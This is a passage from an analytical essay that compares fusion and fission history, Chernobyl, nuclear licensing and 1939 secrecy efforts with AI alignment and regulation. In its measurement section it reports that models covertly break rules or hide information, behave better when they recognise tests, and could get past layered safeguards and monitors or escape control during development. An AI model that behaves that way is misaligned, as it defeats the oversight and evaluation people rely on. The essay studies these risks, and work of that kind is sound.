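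Private companies are promising results much sooner. The World Nuclear Association cites an industry survey in which 56 companies had raised $14.2 billion, $4.5 billion of it in the year to July 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised about $4 billion and is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Stronger magnets let SPARC be much smaller than ITER, and the company designed it for a gain above 10. In August 2026 the company's head of content wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" with low-power runs, and that a gain above 1 would come later (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company wants to supply electricity from a first power plant in the early 2030s.

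Helion has gone further and promised Microsoft fusion electricity from 2028. In February 2026 it reported a temperature of 150 million degrees and measurable fusion, but no net energy. It now expects full power in 2029 or 2030. Pacific Fusion hopes that by 2030 its machine will produce more fusion energy than it initially stores. These are the companies' own forecasts, made while they are raising money. As of August 2026, NIF was still the only machine with a gain above 1.

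### Why it took so long

The gap between the first fusion bomb and controlled fusion depends on the milestone chosen, so seventy years is not a general measure of how much longer it takes to control a technology than to release it. JET first produced a substantial amount of controlled fusion power in November 1991, 39 years after Ivy Mike. The seventy-year figure is based on the first net gain at the target, and the gap to the first commercial plant would be longer still.

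Governments also wanted the bomb much more than the power plant. Six years of design work on ITER produced a $6 billion plan. The United States then withdrew, and the other partners had to redesign the machine at half the price. The United States rejoined in 2003, and the partners took until 2005 to agree on a site. In 2008 Princeton abandoned a half-built stellarator because of cost overruns and lack of funds. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Alcator C-Mod set a record for plasma pressure in September 2016, the year its government funding ended. Nobody knows how much sooner a better-funded programme would have succeeded. The flat stretch after 1995 is partly due to the years it took to agree on, pay for and build the next large machine, so it doesn't reflect only the difficulty of the physics.

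Fusion power also had competitors. Coal, gas and fission plants were already selling electricity, and wind and solar power later became cheap, so a country could meet its demand for electricity without fusion. Generals had no comparable substitute for a hydrogen bomb. Even a working fusion plant will have to compete on cost, which will be difficult because plasma produces much less power per cubic metre than solid fission fuel, so the plant has to be larger and more expensive for the same output.

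Fission was controlled in a reactor before anyone had a bomb, whereas fusion bombs came before controlled fusion. The order for fusion reflects the particular difficulty of holding a hot plasma, so this case alone can't show how far alignment will lag behind AI capability. It does show that success at releasing energy may contribute very little to controlling it. By the end of the 1950s, three countries had tested hydrogen bombs, but their best magnetic machines were still more than a hundred thousand times short of ignition.

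### A number that alignment research lacks

In 1969 fusion researchers could calculate how far their best tokamak was from ignition. Alignment researchers can report that one model lies less often than another on a certain test, but they have no agreed scale on which to place the two models, and they don't know where on such a scale a system would be safe.

The triple product is trusted because of the theory behind it. Lawson worked out the threshold when every existing machine was far below it, and his reasoning applies both to plasma confined by magnets and to pellets hit by lasers. Rival groups can also check one another's figures, since a plasma behaves the same way whoever measures it. When Soviet physicists reported surprisingly high temperatures in T-3, a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them in 1969.

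AI researchers have a similar measure for capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) rates models by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure is cruder than the triple product because it depends on the choice of tasks and has no threshold derived from theory, but it lets people plot progress over several years. It does not measure whether a system does what its users intend.

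Recent attempts to measure alignment are mostly tests of behaviour. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model simulates users and software tools while another scores the tested model's behaviour for deception, flattery, power-seeking and other faults. Its first trial tested 14 leading models in 111 scenarios. With Petri, it takes much less work to compare models and to find faults nobody had thought to look for. But the scores depend on the scenarios and the AI judge, so changing either could change how the models rank.

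A more focused measure is the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour before acting. On 26 kinds of test unlike its training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this recognition made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and the rate alone is not enough to estimate how much.

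Even a perfect score would not rule out many failures in use. If a model passes N independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N. After 10,000 clean tests that limit is 0.03%, so a model handling a billion requests a day could still fail 300,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which isn't true if the model can recognise a test. The proof Russell hopes for, that a machine can't do serious harm, would avoid the sampling problem, but nobody has one for a leading system.

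Safety scores can also rise for the wrong reason. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that results on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general capability, so a developer could report progress on safety after only training a larger model. Fusion has a milder version of this problem. Wurzel and Hsu warn that people should look carefully at the temperature behind any triple-product claim. Physicists can catch a misleading claim because they know from theory that extra density can't make up for fuel that is too cool. Alignment researchers have no theory for judging whether a good score for honesty can make up for a bad one for power-seeking, so any single number that combines such scores depends on how someone chose to weight them.

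## Fission reactors, which were controlled before the bomb existed

Physicists achieved a controlled fission chain reaction before anyone set off an atomic explosion. On 2 December 1942, a team led by Enrico Fermi started Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, followed more than two and a half years later, on 16 July 1945. This order needs an explanation if powerful technologies are generally easier to release than to contain.

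Reactors were controlled first largely because the bomb programme needed them to make plutonium-239. Fermi's pile produced only half a watt on its first day, but it proved that a steady chain reaction was possible. Much larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, later made the plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and did not depend on a reactor, so only one of the two routes to a bomb required a controlled chain reaction.

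Reactors were also easier to fuel than bombs. When a material such as graphite slows neutrons down, they split uranium-235 so readily that even natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs highly concentrated fissile material, and the United States took until the summer of 1945 to make enough. That the reactor came first is therefore weak evidence that anyone prioritized caution, and AI companies face no similar requirement that would delay the more dangerous technology.

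### The day of the experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, retells the experiment hour by hour in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The pile consisted of alternating layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1, the level at which a chain reaction sustains itself, between the 56th and 57th layers. A crew led by Herbert Anderson finished the 57th layer on the night of 1 December. Anderson padlocked the control rods in place and went home. The rods were wooden strips covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

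The next morning the team removed all the rods but one, and Fermi had the last one pulled out in stages. After the first stage he pointed to the spot on the graph where the radiation would level off, and a few minutes later it did. At 11.30 an automatic emergency rod crashed into the pile and shut it down, although k was still below 1, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3.25 he ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing. He let the pile run for 28 minutes, with the radiation doubling every two minutes, and then stopped it.

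Fermi could predict the levelling off because a chain with k below 1 has a finite total. One neutron leads on average to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons in all, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. As the crew added layers, the neutron count rose and its reciprocal fell towards zero. By plotting the reciprocal against the number of layers, the physicists could see where the threshold lay before they reached it.

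### What delayed neutrons do

Knowing where the threshold is would not have helped much if the reaction had then grown too fast to stop. Most fission neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear almost at once. *Nuclear Reactions* (Denker, 2021) puts the prompt timescale at about 100 microseconds in a reactor with a moderator, the material that slows neutrons. That allows 10,000 steps in a second, so if k is 1.001 and all the neutrons are prompt, the power grows each second by a factor of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. In a graphite pile neutrons live longer, around a thousandth of a second, but the power would still nearly triple every second.

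Operators can control a reactor because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission arrive late. These delayed neutrons come from the radioactive decay of fission fragments, on average some 13 seconds after the fission. Though few, they are late enough to determine how quickly the whole reaction changes.

Let x be the amount by which k exceeds 1, and let β be the delayed share, 0.0065. While x is smaller than β, the prompt neutrons can't keep the chain going by themselves, because each one leads to only 1 − (β − x) further prompt neutrons. A delayed neutron therefore starts a burst that dies out after about 1/(β − x) neutrons. A share β of those neutrons will be late in their turn, so each delayed neutron leads to

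β/(β − x)

new delayed neutrons about 13 seconds later. With x = 0.001 that is 0.0065/0.0055, or 1.18. The power rises by roughly 18% every 13 seconds, and takes about 72 seconds to grow by a factor of e, which is about 2.7. An operator has plenty of time to push a rod back in.

That time shrinks quickly as k rises. The figures below follow from the same model, with a prompt lifetime of 0.0001 seconds.

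| k | Excess over 1 | Time for the power to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.10% | 72 seconds |
| 1.003 | 0.30% | 15 seconds |
| 1.005 | 0.50% | 4 seconds |
| 1.006 | 0.60% | 1.3 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.65% | 0.45 seconds |
| 1.007 | 0.70% | 0.17 seconds |
| 1.0075 | 0.75% | 0.1 seconds |

When k exceeds 1 by 0.65%, the reactor is prompt critical, meaning that the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without waiting for the delayed ones. According to Yudkowsky, k in Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way to prompt critical.

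Physicists discovered delayed neutrons in 1939. If uranium had produced none, reactors of the usual kind would have been, in Denker's word, "unmanageable". Nobody designed this margin, and control came early partly through the luck that fission fragments emit some neutrons after a delay.

A reactor can pass the threshold without disaster if heat lowers k. In a TRIGA, a research reactor that American physicists designed in the 1950s, hot fuel lowers k almost instantly. Operators deliberately push these reactors beyond prompt critical. Power rises to a thousand megawatts or more for a few hundredths of a second, and then the hot fuel brings it back down before anyone touches a control. At Chernobyl, heat raised k instead.

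### Chernobyl, step by step

The reactor that exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, which uses graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to carry away heat. The Bowdoin College course page *Technological Momentum and System Failure* explains that it was cheaper to build than the pressurised water reactors popular in the West. It had no containment structure.

In most Western reactors the water is also the moderator, so when it boils away the reaction weakens. In an RBMK the moderator is graphite, and the water mainly absorbs neutrons. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons and k rose, which produced more heat and more boiling. The control rods also had a fault. Their lower ends had graphite sections, and a rod lowered from the very top pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised k there for the first few seconds instead of lowering it. The rods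 took about 18 seconds to go all the way in.

The accident happened during a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would take some time to start, and engineers wanted to know whether the slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in the meantime.

1. On the afternoon of 25 April the operators were already lowering the power when the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to keep supplying electricity. They resumed after 11 p.m., and the test fell to a night shift with little time to prepare.
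2. At 28 minutes past midnight the power dropped to about 30 megawatts of heat. The plan called for at least 700, and full power was 3,200. Xenon-135, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up and holding the reaction down.
3. To make up for the xenon, the operators pulled out almost all the control rods and got the power back to 200 megawatts. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and they had about eight. They also ran extra pumps, which left the water close to boiling, and blocked some of the signals that would have shut the reactor down automatically.
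4. At 1.23 and 4 seconds they cut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps that it powered slowed down with it, less water flowed through the core, and more of it boiled.
5. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency button. Nearly all the rods started down from the top together, and k jumped in the lower part of the core.
6. The reactor went past prompt critical. Its threshold was nearer 0.5% than 0.65%, because plutonium had built up in the fuel and releases fewer delayed neutrons than uranium does. By Soviet estimates the power reached about a hundred times its full level within four seconds. The fuel shattered, and steam blew the reactor apart.

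Orange Pill Wiki's *Chernobyl* presents the accident as the leading example of a safety system that is itself the risk. This is true of the last few seconds, when the emergency rods set off the final surge, but the test only exposed existing design faults. In 1983, Soviet specialists had seen the rods raise k during tests at another RBMK in Lithuania, and nobody made sure the operators at Chernobyl understood the danger. The Soviet account of 1986 mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, shifted much of the blame to the design and the poor safety culture around it.

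After Chernobyl, engineers corrected the faults in the other RBMKs by changing the rods and the fuel, and a few of those reactors still run in Russia, but nobody could undo the release. About thirty people died within months, estimates of later cancer deaths run from about 4,000 into the tens of thousands, and people still can't live in most of the zone around the plant. Forty-three years after Fermi's pile, controlling a chain reaction was a well-understood skill, yet control still failed in a cheaply designed reactor under unusual conditions.

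### Two lessons from the same pile

Physicists needed years to build Fermi's pile, but once it worked, the reaction ran on the timescale of neutrons. In 2008 Yudkowsky used this example to warn against judging how fast an AI could improve by the slow pace of AI research at the time. He considered this the same mistake as judging the speed of a chain reaction by the pace of physics research.

Yudkowsky also applied k to AI systems that improve themselves, where it is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.9994, a first improvement leads to about 1,700 in all and the process stops, but if k is 1.0006, the process need not stop. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, so a steady increase in effort can produce a sudden change in the result. He concluded that researchers have to work out how to make an AI friendly before they build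 a generally intelligent one, since there may be little warning and no time to do it afterwards.

Yudkowsky called the analogy loose, and it is loose in two ways. One fission in Fermi's pile did not make the next one harder, but research tends to use up its easy ideas first, so k could fall as an AI improves. It could also rise, if a better AI is better at finding ideas. The analogy doesn't show which effect is larger.

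The other gap is the delay. Some improvements to an AI system need only a little computing. Others have to wait for a long training run, a new generation of chips or a manager's decision, and these act like delayed neutrons. The slow improvements limit the pace, as in the table, unless the quick ones can sustain the process alone. So a company that wanted an early warning would track both how fast its models are improving and how much of its research cycle can run without waiting for people or hardware. Yudkowsky comes close to this point when he writes that an unfriendly AI might rush ahead and "go prompt critical".

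He returned to the pile in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, written with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, as an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This time the lesson is about understanding. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, had wanted the experiment outside the city, but the building for it was late. The physicist Arthur Compton, Fermi's host, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. School dropouts waiting to be drafted stacked the bricks. The science administrator James Conant reportedly turned white when he learned the details.

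Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nothing went wrong because Fermi knew in advance how the pile would behave and where to stop. Without someone who understood this, inspectors and rulebooks would not have helped, because no inspector would have known what to look for. They think AI developers are very far from understanding their systems as well as Fermi understood his. They also see disagreement among scientists about where a dangerous threshold lies as a reason to stop moving toward it, rather than as reassurance.

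Yudkowsky and Soares make the experiment look more casual than it was. Yudkowsky's earlier version includes the emergency rod whose release led everyone to break for lunch. There was also a weighted rod on a rope, with a man ready to cut the rope, and three more men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. These simple precautions were meant for the case in which Fermi's calculations were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also exaggerate in calling 0.65% the margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. Exceeding it can destroy a reactor, as at Chernobyl, but a bomb needs a much higher k and a chain reaction whose steps are thousands of times shorter.

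They do accept that Fermi could have been wrong, and give the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test that was far more powerful than expected because its designers had treated one form of lithium as inert. If a similar surprise had raised k in Fermi's pile faster than anyone could react, part of Chicago might have become uninhabitable.

Such a surprise came two years later, in September 1944, when the first large reactor at Hanford started normally and then, within a day, faded and shut itself down. The cause was xenon-135, which Fermi's reactor had run at too low a power to produce in noticeable amounts. The Hanford reactor recovered because engineers at DuPont, the company that built it, had made room for about 2,000 channels of fuel when the physicists asked for 1,500, and the extra fuel was enough to overcome the xenon. Knowledge of the physics had been enough in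 Chicago, but at Hanford the physicists had missed something important, and the safety margin made up for it. AI developers who understand their systems less well than Fermi understood his need margins even more, but they also have to know which quantity to leave a margin in.

### One chance in ten million

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, a late 2025 interview by Damian Whitworth, Stuart Russell compared the risks of nuclear power and AI. He took one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is much worse, he put its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The interview also gives company heads' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concluded that AI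 systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Russell introduced the nuclear figure with an "if" and named no regulator. The closest official number is probably the British nuclear regulator's objective, a chance below one in ten million a year that accidents at a site kill a hundred people or more, although the regulator's limit is a hundred times looser. The American benchmark for core damage is about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The industry's record is worse than either. Counting only Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl, and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, there have been five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, which is 2,500 times as often as one in ten million.

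Russell's ratio doesn't follow from the other numbers either. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives ten million, and dividing 25% by one in a billion gives 250 million, so his own figures give a higher ratio than he states. But those percentages are for a catastrophe at any time, while the nuclear figure is for a single year. If the risk is spread evenly over twenty years, 10% becomes about 0.5% a year and 25% becomes about 1.4%. The ratio is then about 500,000 to 14 million, which overlaps with the top of Russell's range. The company heads were also talking about catastrophic harm in general, not only extinction.

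All this matters less because the gap is so wide. Even if the lowest of the three estimates were a thousand times too high, the yearly risk would still be about 500 times Russell's more lenient limit for extinction. The main weakness is that the percentages are personal opinions, not the results of calculation. Even so, they come from the people building the systems, and no regulator would license a reactor if the company behind it put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten.

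In a 2023 World Economic Forum podcast, Russell argued that a company that can't make its AI system follow the rules should not release it. AI companies complain that it is hard to stop their models from giving dangerous answers, but he said a nuclear operator could not use the same excuse about stopping its plant from exploding. He also thought the nuclear industry had two advantages, because Hiroshima had shown everyone what an uncontrolled reaction does and regulation was there from the beginning. He said most AI developers don't think about safety at all. That is less true now, since the leading companies employ safety teams and test their models before release, though they still mostly set their own limits.

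### Making the developer show that the risk is low

Several proposals would create a version of the reactor licence for AI. Hatz singles out work by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues on "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation. A developer would have to demonstrate that certain risks stay below levels set in advance. The state could refuse permission if the developer failed to do so, whereas under ordinary product law somebody usually has to show that a product is dangerous before the state can act against it.

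The rest of the system in Hatz's review resembles the regulation of nuclear power stations. One outside body would oversee development, testing and use, and would need enough expertise to challenge the companies. Private auditors might check security and management, while public inspectors test the models. Developers would decide beforehand which events count as reportable incidents, so that nobody could change the definition afterwards to exclude an embarrassing one. Hatz finds this part of the literature fairly optimistic, perhaps because domestic rules need no agreement between rival states.

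Some details don't transfer well to AI. A new reactor contains negligible dangerous radioactivity until it has fuel and a chain reaction, so a regulator can inspect the finished building first. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a proposal for safety records and legal responsibility in frontier AI, stresses that an AI model can be dangerous during development, because it could escape control or be stolen. A licence that applied only at release would come too late to prevent either.

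The same proposal borrows from nuclear liability law. As Hatz describes it, that law often makes the operator responsible for damage, caps the amount, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Victims know whom to claim against, which would help with AI, where the developer, the customer and the user can each blame the others. However, the cap means the operator never has to pay the full cost of the worst accidents, so its insurance premium is too low for the risk. Liability can't replace a rule that applies beforehand if a catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

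Military use puts safety thresholds at risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom, in which governments accept weaker safety and security standards for AI in order to adopt it quickly. It argues that large AI models should have to meet the same risk thresholds as other critical and defence systems. The government buying the AI may also be the one that sets the thresholds, which are useful only if they hold when the buyer is in a hurry.

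### Whether anyone can calculate the risk

A more basic objection is that engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor and nobody can calculate the risk of an advanced AI system. Reactor engineers break an accident down into events whose frequency they know. Say a plant loses its outside electricity once in twenty years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is

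0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. If one generator failure in twenty has a cause that stops both machines, such as bad fuel, the chance rises to about one in 15,000. Shared causes can matter more than everything else in the calculation. At Fukushima a single tsunami knocked out all but one of the plant's emergency generators.

AI has neither the list of events nor the frequencies. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2008, when he wrote that AI has no actuarial record like the one for asteroid strikes, and no precise, confirmed model for calculating a limit on the risk. Shared causes of failure are also a much bigger problem for AI than for reactors, where a faulty valve is usually an accident. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second model to monitor it and have people review what the monitor flags. Multiplying the three failure rates would understate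 the risk if the model, or a user, is looking for behaviour that gets past all three.

It would take 30 million reactor-years without a meltdown to show by testing alone that the meltdown rate is as low as one in ten million per reactor-year, by the same 3/N rule that limits what failure-free tests of an AI model can show. The world's 440 or so power reactors would need almost 70,000 years to accumulate that much operation. Nuclear engineers can claim such low rates only because they have a trustworthy model of how a reactor fails.

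Supporters of reactor-style rules can reply that nuclear engineers once had no such model. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on a history of nuclear risk, describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission tried in the 1970s to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident when none had happened. The commission wanted largely to reassure the public, and it gave the task to Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1975 his team put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 a year for each reactor. In 1978 a review panel found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary.

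Two months after that, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error above the giant pipe breaks that regulators were focused on at the time. The team's overall risk estimate was unreliable, but its ranking of the dangers was good, and regulators came to depend on the method. An early attempt to quantify AI risk could be useful in the same way, even if its overall estimate is unreliable.

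American regulators had also licensed reactors for two decades before they had any such number. They gave operators a list of accidents that a plant had to withstand and required it to stay safe if any single important component failed. AI rules could similarly require a developer to show, for example, that the failure of any single safeguard wouldn't lead to disaster. For a weak model, the developer could argue that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, which requires no probabilities, but that argument stops working as models become more capable.

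The reply has its limits, because Rasmussen could draw on accepted physics and on records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI system can go wrong. The objection is therefore strong against a numerical threshold such as one in 100 million, since a developer who claimed to meet it would be guessing, but regulators could still require the developer to argue that its system is safe. If no convincing argument exists for the most capable systems, a strict licence amounts to a ban on them for now. Russell would accept that, but people who expect great benefits from those systems would see it as a reason to reject the whole approach.

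### Operators, rivals and users

Nuclear operators share responsibility for safety with the state. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Bhardwaj argues that a disaster at one AI company could ruin all of them, and that they could copy the way nuclear operators learned to regulate themselves. After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Insurers take the grades into account, so a badly run plant costs more to insure.

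That worked partly because most of the power companies sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The power companies also answered to a government regulator that could close a plant. Bhardwaj still considers government rules essential and presents self-regulation as something AI companies can start sooner.

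In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) lists three parts of the analogy that she thinks analysts have neglected: nuclear and AI safety, command and control, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She also points out that much of the harm from AI would occur after a model is released, when people use it for malicious ends. Reactor rules were not written for that kind of harm. A power station's customers receive only electricity, so a licence for the plant covers nearly all of the danger, whereas a licence for an AI developer would also have to cover what its customers can do with the model.

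## The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Before any nuclear reactor existed, a few physicists tried to contain the knowledge of how to build one. This section covers the period from 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb.

### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was talking moonshine. His exact words are uncertain because *The Times* reported them in indirect speech, which later writers turned into slightly different quotations. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in the newspaper. He recalled that he was waiting at a traffic light when he realised that an element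 that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction.

Russell's slides date Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction to 12 September 1933. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that it may have come a few days later, and that Szilard may not yet have seen that the reaction could grow exponentially. The slides also place Szilard's remark that the world was "headed for grief" directly below the 1933 date, but Russell's 2014 comment on Edge makes clear that Szilard was describing an experiment of March 1939.

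In his slides, Russell uses the story to answer people who say that advanced AI will never happen. He had already used it against Brooks on Edge, writing that the gap between an expert's denial and the breakthrough may be a matter of hours. But the breakthrough that came within hours in this case was only an idea, and the first reactor took another nine years and the first bomb nearly twelve.

Szilard also hadn't found a reaction that would make his idea work. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Katja Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, whether other physicists should have listened to Szilard. Wellerstein thought they had good reason not to, because Szilard was assuming a process that nobody had observed and mixing it with several wrong ideas. Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew, in which most particles missed their targets and the experimenter put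 in far more energy than came out.

People still tell this story because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, and they rarely tell stories about dismissals that were right. In 1989 most physicists rejected two chemists' claim to have produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. In 2011 most doubted a report of particles travelling faster than light, an error later traced to a loose cable. If experts dismiss 100 ideas and three of them work, a collection of famous blunders will contain only those three. Ord argues from such blunders that a confident dismissal is weaker evidence than people think, but to show this he would need to count the correct dismissals too.

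Russell's argument requires less than this, because he claims in his slides only that a non-negligible chance of superintelligence in the medium term is enough reason to start work on control. Rutherford's mistake supports that claim by showing that the best-informed person in a field can be wrong about what is possible within a decade.

### A secret patent

Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934. Patents normally make an invention public, but British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and keep it secret. Szilard warned the government of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", and in 1936 he gave the patent to the Admiralty.

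Accounts differ on why Szilard took out the patent. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), presents it as Szilard's only means of controlling how others used his work. Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted to interest officials enough to pay for experiments. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a 72-page study of Szilard by Grace, leaves the question open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction independently of Szilard in 1934.

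In 1935 Szilard also suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected that he was after money. Szilard expected this, and wrote that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

### The appeal of 1939

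The discovery of fission, announced in January 1939, gave Szilard the reaction he had been missing, but no one yet knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to continue the chain. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered unlikely and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions.

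On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research in Paris. He said that a bomb might be possible and that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No cable arrived, so the French team assumed the idea had been dropped, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

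Fermi and Szilard had meanwhile found the same thing at Columbia University. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to wait. This was the kind of vote that, as Ord points out, Bostrom and colleagues recommend as a safeguard against the unilateralist's curse, but Joliot-Curie had no part in it.

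The physicists then proposed a wider scheme in which authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, a competing group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr joined them despite his doubts. Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled the proposal to Paris on 31 March.

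The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from fission. Those were the delayed neutrons that make reactors controllable, and they were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But the news service had wrongly described the French result as confirming the American one. Szilard cabled an explanation, and Joliot-Curie answered the same day that he would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

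Joliot-Curie had several reasons for refusing. He believed in open science, and as far as he knew only two refugees with loose ties to Columbia backed the pact, so he doubted that other laboratories would keep to it. He also needed to publish first to raise money for research into nuclear power, which Ord counts as a conflict of interest. He expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. And he thought that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years off, if it was possible at all. Weart thinks he was right about the only kind of bomb anyone had yet imagined. His refusal was enough on its own to defeat the scheme, though it was not reckless.

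The article had immediate effects. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office, and officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. MIRI concludes that the article caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Weart claims only that it set off government-backed research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

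If the French physicists had stayed silent, they would probably have delayed this by months at most. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Counting the neutrons released by fission was harder, and according to Weart only the Paris and Columbia groups were then attempting it, but any good laboratory that suspected a chain reaction had a reason to try.

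### Censorship by the journals

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American scientists mostly continued. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists whose careers would suffer if they could not publish. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

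Szilard privately withheld his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton showed him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissile element, later called plutonium. Turner agreed to delay publishing it. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and had not recognized its relevance to bombs.

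Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just joined a National Academy of Sciences committee, and he used the position to write to journal editors on his own initiative. He asked them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would publish the harmless ones, circulate the sensitive ones to a few people, and eventually print those too, with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the censorship was complete.

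Breit succeeded without government involvement, partly because France was collapsing as he wrote, which led physicists who had opposed secrecy in 1939 to accept it. He also needed only a few American editors to agree. The French had worried about losing credit, so he promised to preserve the papers' submission dates.

### Fermi's graphite and Bothe's

Historians have most often credited one withheld result, a measurement of neutron absorption in carbon, with harming the German programme. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator that absorbs very few neutrons. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior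 physicist at Columbia, repeated the request.

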